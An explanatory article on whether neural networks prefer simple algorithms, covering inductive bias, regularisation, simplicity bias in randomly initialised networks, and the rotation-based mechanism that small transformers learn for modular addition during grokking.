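# Do neural networks prefer simple algorithms? Inductive bias, regularisation and heuristics

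## What is an inductive bias, and what would make a solution simple?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an optimiser compares the network's outputs with the correct answers for a set of examples, measures the error as a single number, the loss, and changes every weight slightly to reduce it. Modern networks have so many weights that many different settings fit the same examples perfectly but can produce different outputs for other inputs. A network's inductive bias is whatever makes training settle on one of these settings. Researchers disagree about whether that bias favours short, general procedures or something messier. Much of the evidence comes from small tasks with a known correct procedure, where researchers can compare what a network computes with what it should compute.

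### One task and three ways to fit it

Addition modulo 113 is such a task. The answer is the sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 112, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 60 and 70 give 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on this task. They used 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions for training, about 3,831, and kept the other 8,938 for testing.

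The crudest way to fit the training pairs is a lookup table, which stores each answer separately. One answer out of 113 takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, so the full table takes about 87,100 bits and the training part about 26,100. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, calculate the information needed to memorise a modular arithmetic dataset in essentially the same way, multiplying the number of labels by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. They add that the task may have a far more compact algorithmic description. In Python, the rule is `(a + b) % 113`, which takes thirteen characters, or 104 bits. It also gives the answers for the hidden pairs, which a table of the training answers does not.

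An algorithm here means a procedure that has one short description and is correct for every input. It need not be the method taught in school. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks place each number on a circle, at an angle of 2πk/113 times the number for some whole number k, and add numbers by adding their angles. The networks then score every candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum only at the correct c. The main network in the study sums these scores over five values of k.

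Heuristics lie between the table and the algorithm. They are rules that cover only some inputs or are right only most of the time. In modular addition, for example, if both numbers are below 57, the answer is odd exactly when one of them is odd and the other even. This rule is right for all 3,249 pairs it covers, but it only halves the number of possible answers. Without its condition, it holds for 6,441 of the 12,769 pairs, about as often as guessing would. A useful solution of this kind therefore needs many rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes examples from the language model Llama3-8B. For the question 226 − 68, one unit becomes active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other units respond to other patterns, and their combined effect favours 158.

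The network probably has enough capacity to store the whole table. The layer sizes that Nanda and colleagues report imply about 227,000 weights. Song and Ye trained small transformers on random labels until they could store no more, and measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per weight. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-family models. Neither measurement used this exact network, so the comparison is rough, but the lower figure would give room for about two copies of the table and the higher one for about nine.

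Capacity affects which solution a network learns mostly when the network is small. Song and Ye trained networks on modular division, using half the pairs for training. For several primes, including 113, the smallest networks that got nearly every answer right had slightly fewer weights than Song and Ye estimated were needed to store the training answers, so those networks must have learned a more compact solution. Somewhat larger networks had room to store the answers but still generalised straight away, so something other than capacity determines which solution they learn.

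### Why every learner needs a bias

Mitchell's *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) gave the definition that most later work starts from. As Gordon and desJardins quote it, a bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict consistency with the examples. A bias in this sense is not a fault, since a learner without one could only repeat the training answers.

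The no-free-lunch argument makes this exact. Suppose that every way of filling the 8,938 hidden cells of the addition table is equally likely. Any answer a learner gives for a hidden cell is then correct in one in 113 of the possible fillings. Every learner therefore averages 0.9 per cent on the hidden cells, whether it uses the trigonometric procedure or guesses at random. Wolpert and Schaffer proved versions of this in the 1990s. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) recounts the result for problems with two labels, where every learner averages 50 per cent on unseen examples over all problems. Goldblum and colleagues object to the averaging. Nearly all the fillings in that average are patternless, since at most one string of bits in 512 can be described in at least ten fewer bits than it contains. Real datasets compress well, and the addition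 table compresses by a factor of more than 800. A learner can therefore do well on structured problems while doing worse on problems that nobody meets.

A learning method cannot do well on every problem, even when every problem has a rule behind it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument about predicting a sequence of zeros and ones. For any computable prediction method, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the method gave a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, since a program can generate it by running the method, but the method never learns to predict it. So the useful question about a network is which bias it has, and whether that bias suits the task.

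### Where the bias comes from

Part of a network's inductive bias comes from its architecture. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a deep multilayer perceptron (a plain stack of fully connected layers), which is biased towards building complicated functions by composing simpler ones.

Another part of the inductive bias comes from the optimiser and the initial weights, as in this example with two weights. Suppose the model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the only training example is the input (1, 2) with the answer 2. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 fits it. Gradient descent on the squared error can move the weights only along the direction of the input, so it reaches (0.4, 0.8) if it starts at (0, 0) and (2.4, −0.2) if it starts at (2, −1). Both solutions have zero training error, but on the new input (1, 0) the first outputs 0.4 and the second outputs 2.4.

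The solution (0.4, 0.8) is also the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. The same holds for linear regression in general when there are at least as many weights as examples and training starts from zero. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses this result, which is due to Zhang and colleagues. Researchers call the preference for small weights an implicit bias because nobody specified it. How far it carries over to deep networks is less settled. The review *Deep learning* (2021) says only that training algorithms "appear to induce a bias" that selects among the models that fit the data exactly.

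Regularisation is a bias added on purpose, usually as a penalty in the loss. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) argues that it cannot explain the success of deep learning, because networks generalise well without it. Part of the evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that image classifiers lost only a little test accuracy when weight decay, data augmentation and dropout (randomly silencing units during training) were all switched off. On modular addition, however, Nanda and colleagues saw no delayed generalisation without regularisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues reserve "inductive bias" for tie-breaking among perfect fits and "regularisation" for giving up some fit for simplicity. A penalty on weights does both, so regularisation counts here as one source of inductive bias.

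The data fit awkwardly into this list because Mitchell's definition excludes agreement with the examples, but choices about the data still shape the bias. The networks of Nanda and colleagues receive each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 is next to 6. If the same network received the numbers as binary digits, the correct answers would be the same, but different solutions would be easy to learn.

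### Restriction, preference and representation

A restriction bias rules out some solutions, while a preference bias keeps them available but ranks them. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls the second kind soft and illustrates both with polynomials. Allowing only straight lines is a restriction. The soft version allows a high-order polynomial but adds the penalty Σ γʲwⱼ² to the loss, where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is larger than 1, so higher powers are penalised more heavily. The fit is a line if the data lie on one, but it can use higher powers if they don't. Wilson's example of a restriction built into an architecture is the convolutional network, which processes every patch of an image with the same weights. One could soften this restriction by starting from a fully connected network and penalising every departure from the convolutional pattern.

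Wilson holds that restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. This view is supported by work on symmetry, where a soft preference often did as well as a hard constraint on perfectly symmetric data and much better on data with only approximate symmetry. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (Glowacki, 2026) tested a soft symmetry penalty on a classifier for the particle jets that colliders produce. Accuracy on the familiar kinds of jet was about 94 per cent with or without the penalty. On jets from top quarks, which were not in the training data, the score for separating the classes was 0.53 with the penalty and 0.42 without it, where guessing gives 0.5. Neither score is good, and each is based on three training runs, but they illustrate that two solutions can be indistinguishable on familiar data and differ elsewhere.

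The representational part of the bias comes from what an architecture can express and how compactly its weights can express it. The transformer for modular addition represents each symbol with its own list of 128 numbers. A position on a circle takes two of them, a sine and a cosine, so the five circles of the trigonometric procedure need only ten numbers per symbol. That is compact for this architecture, though a programmer would hardly think of it as the short solution. This compactness affects the outcome only if something in training favours compact settings, such as a penalty on weights or the path the optimiser takes from its starting point.

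### What "simple" could mean

A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards solutions that are simple by some stated measure. The most general measure is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a string or function x on a fixed universal machine (one that can run any program). No method can compute K in general, but the length of any program that produces x is an upper bound. Wilson uses the file size of a compressed network as such a bound.

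An object's complexity depends on the universal machine used to measure it. By the invariance theorem, switching machines changes every complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translation program. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but, as Sterkenburg stresses, it can be of any size for one given object. For example, somebody could build a machine that prints one particular random table of 87,100 bits when given the single bit 1, and on which every ordinary program begins with a 0. On that machine, the random table is simpler than modular addition. Statements about "short programs" therefore assume a reasonable language, and it is an open question which language is reasonable for neural networks.

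Circuit size measures a function's complexity by the number of gates in the smallest logic circuit that computes it. A logic circuit is a fixed wiring of gates, each of which turns a few bits into one. (In the study of trained networks, "circuit" means the subset of parts that performs a task.) Addition modulo 113 needs about a hundred gates: some 35 to add two seven-bit numbers, about as many to subtract 113, and the rest to choose between the two results. Repeating a step a billion times adds almost nothing to a program's length, but a circuit needs new gates for each repetition unless some shortcut exists.

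The minimum description length principle selects the model that minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model. If the model gives the correct label y probability p(y | x), encoding that label takes −log₂ p(y | x) bits, so confident correct answers take almost none. The calculations below apply this to the 3,831 training answers, allowing a generous 30 characters for writing down the parity heuristic.

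| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the answers, given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | about 0 | 26,100 | 26,100 |
| Lookup table | 26,100 | 0 | 26,100 |
| One parity heuristic | 240 | 25,150 | 25,390 |
| The rule | 104 | 0 | 104 |

The table saves nothing over guessing, since it only moves the bits from one column to the other. The heuristic saves about one bit on each of some 975 training pairs, which is more than the bits needed to describe it. A learner that collected heuristics like this one by one would steadily shorten the description but could still end up far from the rule.

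Short descriptions generalise, according to a classical argument that Wilson states as a bound: if a model takes K bits to describe in a code fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error is at most its training error plus √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n), where n is the number of training examples. For the addition task, with n = 3,831 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the 104-bit rule's error over all pairs is about 10 per cent. The bound for the table is 154 per cent, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

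Sterkenburg and colleagues accept bounds of this type but deny that the bounds justify a preference for simplicity. Anyone may fix a different code in advance and obtain an equally valid bound. The bound is tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the problem. The assumption is plainly true for modular addition, but people have to argue for it in the case of photographs or English text.

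Weight norm, the last of the measures, is a single number for the overall size of the weights. It is the easiest measure to compute and has the least to do with programs. The L1 norm is the sum of absolute values, ‖w‖₁ = Σ|wᵢ|. The L2 norm is usually squared, ‖w‖² = Σwᵢ². Both are properties of the weights, not of the function the network computes. In many networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes the norm but leaves every output the same.

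These measures can rank solutions in opposite orders, as the model with two weights shows. The weights (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.8) both fit its one example. The first pair means "copy the second input", and no other fit has a shorter description. But (0.4, 0.8) has the smaller L2 norm, because its squares sum to 0.8 rather than 1. The L1 norm gives the same ranking as description length, at 1 for (0, 1) and 1.2 for (0.4, 0.8). The number of parameters can also be a poor guide to simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter α but is so flexible that its VC dimension, the standard measure of capacity, is infinite.

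### L1, L2 and weight decay

To penalise a norm, one adds it to the loss L with a strength λ:

L1: L(w) + λ Σ|wᵢ|

L2: L(w) + (λ/2) Σwᵢ²

The L1 penalty pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with the same force λ, however small the weight is, so it tends to set some weights exactly to zero. The L2 penalty pulls with force λwᵢ, which fades as the weight shrinks, so it tends to spread the output over many small weights and seldom removes one completely. In the model with two weights, a weak L1 penalty leads close to (0, 1) and a weak L2 penalty close to (0.4, 0.8), wherever training starts. Both penalties make the fit slightly less accurate. For example, with L2, λ = 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss, the best weights output 1.96 on the training example, where the answer is 2.

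Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With learning rate η, the update is

w ← w − η(∇L + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. For plain gradient descent this is the L2 penalty under another name. Glowacki also gives the usual statistical reading: it amounts to assuming, before any data arrive, that the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero. The equivalence breaks down for optimisers that rescale the gradient separately for each weight, such as Adam, because they rescale the pull of an L2 penalty along with everything else. AdamW, a variant of Adam, applies the shrinking factor (1 − ηλ) outside that rescaling. Nanda and colleagues used AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so each step removed 0.1 per cent of every weight. At that rate a weight that the gradient does not replenish halves about every 700 steps, and their training runs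 lasted 40,000. Any part of a solution that does little to lower the loss disappears long before the end.

Researchers disagree about the combined effect of these biases in practice. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* argues that deep learning works because training finds short programs, "simple, compositional algorithms that explain the data". Nikankin and colleagues conclude from their study of arithmetic that language models instead accumulate heuristics, each valid for some inputs, whose combined contributions usually produce the right answer.

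## Do untrained networks already favour simple functions?

If trained networks prefer simple solutions, the preference could come from the optimiser or from the architecture. Researchers can separate the two by leaving out training. They draw all of a network's weights at random, record its outputs on every input of interest, and repeat this many times with new weights. If some functions turn up much more often than others, the cause must be the architecture or the distribution of the random weights.

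### Drawing weights at random

Every setting of a network's weights produces one function, and many settings can produce the same function. Researchers call this correspondence the parameter-function map. The probability P(f) of a function f is the share of random weight settings that produce it.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured these probabilities for Boolean functions of seven inputs. Each input is 0 or 1, so there are 128 possible input combinations. A function assigns one output bit to each combination, which gives 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible functions. The network had two hidden layers of 40 units and about 2,000 weights. It learned 1,000 randomly chosen functions perfectly, so it could apparently express almost all of them. They then drew 100 million random weight settings.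 Some functions appeared many times, although the chance of seeing even one of them twice would be less than one in 10²² if all functions were equally likely.

The frequent functions were simple. To measure complexity, the team wrote out the 128 output bits in a fixed order and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts the new phrases a compression program finds as it reads the string. A function that always outputs 0 scores very low, and a patternless one scores close to the maximum. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its score rose. The same pattern held for other measures, including the length of the shortest logical expression for the function.

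The theory behind the experiment predicts an upper limit:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where K̃(f) is the estimated complexity, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. The idea comes from the coding theorem of algorithmic information theory. If we feed random bits to a universal machine, the chance that they spell out a particular program of K bits is 2⁻ᴷ, so outputs with short programs come up often. A neural network is not a universal machine, and Valle Pérez and colleagues rely on a weaker version of the theorem for maps that themselves have a short description. They admit that this version is not fully rigorous for short strings and practical complexity measures. Their fit gave a ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0, so ten more units of complexity lower the limit about fourteenfold. The formula says that complex functions must be rare. It does not say that every simple function is common.

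They also trained the network on half of the 128 inputs and compared it with an unbiased learner, which picks at random among all functions that fit the training data. When the target was simple, the network found much simpler functions than the unbiased learner and made fewer errors on the other half of the inputs. This advantage disappeared only when the target was almost as complex as possible.

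A theorem by McAllester connects the two experiments. Let P(U) be the share of random weight settings that fit all m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error of the functions that fit, weighted by P(f), is at most

(ln(1/P(U)) + ln(1/δ) + 2 ln m + 1) / m.

For 64 examples and δ = 0.05, this limits the error rate to 89 per cent if all functions are equally likely, which is worse than guessing. If one in 1,024 random settings of the weights fits the examples, the limit falls to 30 per cent. A network therefore generalises well when random weights already have a fair chance of matching the data.

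### Why a mild preference is not enough

Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so a learner can favour each simple function over each complex one and still almost always end up with a complex one. Suppose that each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK). All the functions of complexity K together then have the probability

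P(K) ∝ 2ᴷ × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

If α = 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. If α = 0.8, a single function of complexity 100 is 2⁶⁴ times less likely than one of complexity 20, but all the functions of complexity 100 together are about 65,000 times more likely than all those of complexity 20.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), tested whether this balance matters by deliberately weakening the bias. Earlier studies could not do this because they used networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, x), and the bias of these networks hardly changes with the size of the weights. The bias does change in networks with tanh units, which squash their input to between −1 and 1. When the random weights are small, similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer, which physicists call the ordered regime.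 When the weights are larger, small differences grow at each layer and the network becomes chaotic.

The team used ten layers of 40 tanh units, the same seven-input Boolean functions, and random weights with a standard deviation σ between 1 and 8. At σ = 1, P(K) was nearly flat. At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the average probability is only 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so one would expect to meet any particular one of them about once in 3 × 10¹³ draws. Almost every draw gave a complex function. (The slope of 0.38 that Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted is not directly comparable with α, because it depends on the units of the complexity measure. A flat P(K) stays flat in any units.)

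*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) also describes the balance by rank. If functions are ranked from most to least likely, their probabilities follow Zipf's law, so each function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. For the Boolean functions, this gives P(f) = 1/(128 ln 2 × rank). The top function then has a probability of about one in 89, and the functions between any rank and twice that rank have a total probability of about 1/128. The thesis proves that a prior of this form is necessary for efficient learning, because a flatter prior gives complex functions too much probability and a steeper one makes many targets too hard to learn.

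### Predicting what training will find

Mingard and colleagues trained networks from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit. On a simple target, networks started at σ = 1 made far fewer errors on the other inputs than networks started at σ = 8. The σ = 1 networks usually found a function simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks usually found a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets. Discarding every solution above a chosen complexity helped an unbiased learner a great deal but hardly changed the results at σ = 1, where training rarely produced such solutions.

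By itself, this comparison does not prove that the prior is responsible, since larger initial weights also change how gradients pass through ten layers. The stronger evidence is a prediction made from the untrained networks. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a function f after seeing a training set S:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S).

The prior P(f) comes from random sampling. The likelihood P(S | f) is 1 if the function gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. Its average over training sets of size m is (1 − ε)ᵐ, where ε is the share of all inputs that the function gets wrong. For example, a function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs gets all 64 examples in a training set right only about once in 850 times. The likelihood therefore depends on the data and the prior on the architecture, and neither depends on the optimiser.

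There are too many functions to calculate this one by one, so the team grouped them by complexity. For each complexity K, they multiplied P(K) by the average likelihood of the five functions with the fewest errors at that level. The result captured the main features of what trained networks found, at both values of σ, for three targets and several training set sizes. Using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference. The averaging is rough, but the method predicts the range of complexity of the functions that training will find, and it does so without simulating any training.

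Evidence from realistic data is less direct. On photographs of objects and images of handwritten digits, larger initial weights and more layers also increased errors and shifted the prior towards complex functions. These systems are too large to calculate the likelihood, so the claim that the same mechanism explains these results rests on their similarity to the earlier results.

### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

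The prediction works only if training behaves somewhat like drawing weights at random until a setting fits all the training data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient on small random batches of examples. In their main experiment, they trained networks with two layers of 1,024 units a million times to tell odd from even, using 10,000 handwritten digits. They identified each trained network's function by its answers for 100 test images, which allowed 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ possible functions, and counted how often each one appeared.

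Sampling random weights directly was impractical, because they would practically never fit 10,000 images. The team instead drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches random networks with infinitely wide layers. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the results from both SGD and the Gaussian process, and their frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.7 per cent of the SGD results and 99.96 per cent of the Gaussian process results. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process. The agreement also held for other optimisers and for data on clothing images and film reviews.

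Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture supplies most of the bias and the optimiser makes smaller corrections, though these still matter in practice. With Adam, for example, changing the batch size from 512 to 32 images cut the error from 2.67 to 1.13 per cent. The agreement between SGD and the Gaussian process also broke down when they gave a fifth of the training images random labels. SGD then averaged 13.4 per cent errors and the Gaussian process 5.8 per cent, and only 24.3 per cent of the SGD results were functions that the Gaussian process also found. Their explanation is that randomly sampling a network's parameters predicts the outcome of training only when some functions are far more probable than others. When the competing functions have more similar probabilities, the optimiser's path matters more.

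The comparison also leaves gaps around feature learning and very long training. Very wide networks can fit data while their internal representations barely change, and the Gaussian process has no learned representations. Mingard's thesis finds that the resemblance to random sampling breaks down when networks learn features, and the 2025 paper suggests that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from the optimiser's biases. Most runs stopped as soon as the network had fitted its training data, although one set continued for 64 more passes with similar results. The runs therefore provide little evidence about solutions that appear only after very long training.

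### Which parts of a network produce the bias

Nearly all of this work used a few standard kinds of unit. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, asked whether the bias belongs to neural networks in general and found that it does not. They gave random networks two continuous inputs and plotted the output over a square, which turns each function into a greyscale picture. One of their complexity measures is the average frequency of the waves that make up the picture,

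C = Σ f̃(k) k / Σ f̃(k),

where f̃(k) is the strength of the waves with frequency k. Smooth pictures score low and finely patterned ones score high. Measures based on polynomials and on compression gave similar rankings.

ReLU networks produced simple functions at every depth and weight size tested. Networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped units produced much more complex functions as layers were added or the weights grew. Two common components counteract this. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, kept complexity very low with all types of unit. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the network to a standard mean and spread, so the size of the weights no longer matters. Multiplying signals with one another, as attention layers do, raises complexity. The width of the network had no effect on complexity.

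Transformers combine some components that favour simple functions with others that favour complex ones. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (pieces of text) from untrained copies of the language model GPT-2. The standard model produced fairly repetitive sequences. The researchers then changed its activation functions, which determine how each unit of the network responds to its input. Using sines or tanh made the sequences more complex, and using ReLUs made them simpler.

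It is possible to build a network with no preference among frequencies. Its random functions look like white noise, and although gradient descent can train it, it is useless in practice because it does not generalise. This supports the view that the architecture matters most, but it also means the simplicity bias comes from particular design choices, such as ReLUs and residual connections, which engineers kept because they worked on the tasks of interest.

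### Tasks for which the bias is wrong

The same study trained networks on a task where smoothness doesn't help. The input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the network must say whether their sum modulo M is at most M/2. As the sum grows, the correct answer flips more often for smaller M. ReLU networks learned the rule for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they fitted the training data perfectly and failed on new lists. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the experimenters scaled up the signals inside them, and they needed more scaling for smaller M. Networks with the remaining activation functions failed at any scale, so matching a network's preferred complexity to the task helped but was not enough.

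In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues then learned the activation function from data, representing it as about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network from new initial weights each time, with the function held fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve results on held-out examples. For image classification, this improved results little, and when the function started as a ReLU, it ended close to a smooth variant already in wide use. On 16 tabular datasets, where decision trees usually beat neural networks, the learned functions closed the gap between the two.

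The largest gains came on 22 algorithmic tasks such as modular arithmetic. These tasks are known for grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after a network has fitted its training data. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation function converged about ten times faster than ReLU networks, and the delay almost disappeared. Scores are percentages of the best result on each task, measured by speed where ReLUs can solve the task and by accuracy where they cannot. A single function learned on all 22 tasks together averaged 61.5 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for ReLUs. Functions learned on one task and applied to all 22 averaged 54.0 per cent, with a range from 22.2 to 80.5, so at least one of them scored higher than the function learned on all the tasks.

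Teney and colleagues conclude that grokking results from a mismatch between the task and the architecture's bias. Their experiment supports this, but the outer loop had already found part of the answer before the final network began to train. The functions it learned for modular addition look like sine waves whose frequency depends on the modulus, and the trigonometric procedure of Nanda and colleagues uses sines and cosines. Some of the networks with learned functions also lost test accuracy when training continued, which did not happen to ReLU networks that had grokked.

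### Does the bias vindicate Occam's razor?

A bias of the form 2⁻ᴷ resembles Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal of prediction that gives every program that could have generated the data a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the program's length. This method eventually succeeds on every computable sequence, but no computer can run it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues suggest that the optimality of Solomonoff induction may help explain why neural networks work so well.

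Sterkenburg objects that the resemblance explains nothing. Solomonoff's predictor can be defined on any universal machine, so any computable learning method counts as an approximation of it for some choice of machine. The ideal predictor succeeds because it gives every computable hypothesis some weight, and it can be defined without mentioning description length. A real network cannot do this, so the ideal predictor's guarantee does not apply to it. On this view, the preference for simple functions is an interesting discovery, but it is one restrictive assumption, and the useful question is which data it holds for.

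The Oxford group's best reply came a year earlier, in an exchange with another philosopher. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) agree that learning theory gives no reason to think simple hypotheses more likely to be true. They defend favouring simple hypotheses as a practical way to search. Complexity has a natural minimum, so a learner who knows nothing about the target can start with the simplest hypotheses and raise the complexity limit until one fits. Searching through hypotheses numbered by some exotic sequence of primes would work equally well only if the learner already knew that the target was among them. They add that, given the no-free-lunch result, the success of networks must reflect structure in the data. They consider the central question to be "why is the data that we care about so simple?"

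This reply is a convincing defence of the method, but accepting it means accepting Sterkenburg's main point that the prior explains generalisation only together with the fact that the data suit it. The modular tasks show that data may not suit the prior even when they have a very short description.

### Simple functions and short programs

In all these experiments, a function is a list of outputs. For addition modulo 113, a lookup table with all 12,769 answers and the 104-bit rule produce the same list, so they are the same function and have the same P(f). Random sampling therefore doesn't reveal which of them a network implements. A function defined on seven bits also doesn't determine what a procedure that computes it would do with an eighth.

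The complexity measures also rank functions differently from program length. In Python, the test for Teney's task is `sum(x) % 10 <= 5` for M = 10 and `sum(x) % 4 <= 2` for M = 4. The second program is one character shorter, yet ReLU networks learn the first rule and not the second. Parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string is odd, is just as easy to program. But its answer changes whenever a single bit changes, and it is hard for standard networks, including transformers, to learn. Written as a logical formula that joins alternatives with "or", where each alternative joins conditions with "and", parity of seven bits needs 64 alternatives. The length of such a formula is closer than program length to a measure of how complex a function is for a network. Mingard's thesis proves that, for a simplified network, this length corresponds to the smallest weight norm that can express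 the function.

The bias counts against a network that memorises its training examples and answers everything else arbitrarily, because such a network would compute a function of nearly maximal complexity, which random weights almost never produce. This helps explain why networks do not simply memorise when a smooth function fits. But the bias does not favour an algorithm over a set of heuristics that together give a fairly smooth output. It also did not lead the networks of Nanda and colleagues straight to modular addition, since the networks fitted their training pairs long before they could answer the hidden ones. The influence that then led them to the rule acted after the training error had reached zero, and most runs in the sampling comparison stopped before that stage.

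## What happens inside a network that moves from memorising to a rule?

A network can go on to learn the rule behind its training questions even after it answers them all correctly and has little error left to reduce. Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI discovered this and reported it in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, using half of all possible questions. Its accuracy on these came close to 100 per cent within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and approached 100 per cent only after nearly a million steps. The researchers named this delay grokking. The loss on the held-out questions rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, so anyone who had stopped training at the first sign of overfitting would have missed the effect.

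The same delay appeared with other operations, including the composition of permutations of five objects, mostly when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. The delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. When the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of the permutation table, each percentage point removed lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent.

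The networks did not always learn a rule just because it was short. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorised their training data but did not generalise within the 100,000 steps allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of the operation's table. They did learn a stranger operation that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even. For modular addition, a plot of the output weights showed the numbers arranged in a ring.

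### Addition as rotation

The ring is a sign of the procedure that Nanda and colleagues found, in which a network adds numbers by adding angles on a circle. For each whole number k that the network uses, called a frequency, its embedding (the list of numbers that stands for each symbol) contains the cosine and sine of the angle θa, where θ = 2πk/p and p is the modulus. The next layers combine the two inputs by the standard trigonometric identities:

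cos θ(a + b) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb

sin θ(a + b) = sin θa cos θb + cos θa sin θb

The output weights then give every candidate answer c a score:

cos θ(a + b − c) = cos θ(a + b) cos θc + sin θ(a + b) sin θc.

The network needs no separate step to check whether the sum exceeds the modulus, because a full turn around the circle leads back to the same point.

Take 3 + 6 modulo 7, with k = 1. Each unit step is a seventh of a turn, so 3 lies at 154.3 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 6 lies at 308.6 degrees, with cosine 0.62 and sine −0.78. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum. This is the point at 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. The scores are as follows:

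| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer already scores highest, but its neighbours are close behind. Adding a second frequency, twice the first, increases the lead from 0.38 to 1.60 because these neighbours are further round the circle at that frequency. Adding k = 3 as well gives the right answer a score of 3 and each of the others −0.5. The network converts scores into probabilities, so a larger lead means a more confident answer and a lower loss.

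With a modulus of 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the closest wrong one. At frequency 14, a candidate that is wrong by eight scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The same candidate scores −0.99 at frequency 35, so combining the two widens the gap. The main network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all counted equally, this candidate would score 1.40 in total, against 5 for the right answer.

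Multiplication is the hard part of the identities for a network, because its layers mostly add. Here the attention layer does the multiplying. Each attention head computes how much to copy from each input position and multiplies the copied content by that amount. In two of the four heads, both the amount and the content are waves of the same frequency, so their product contains terms such as cos θa cos θb.

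### How well the evidence supports this account

A pattern in the weights might not affect the network's answers, so Nanda and colleagues tested the account by ablation, removing or replacing parts of the network and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. Keeping only the components of the five frequencies cut the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest was mostly noise. The sines and cosines reach the output through ten directions in the activity of the last hidden layer. Blocking these ten directions raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing.

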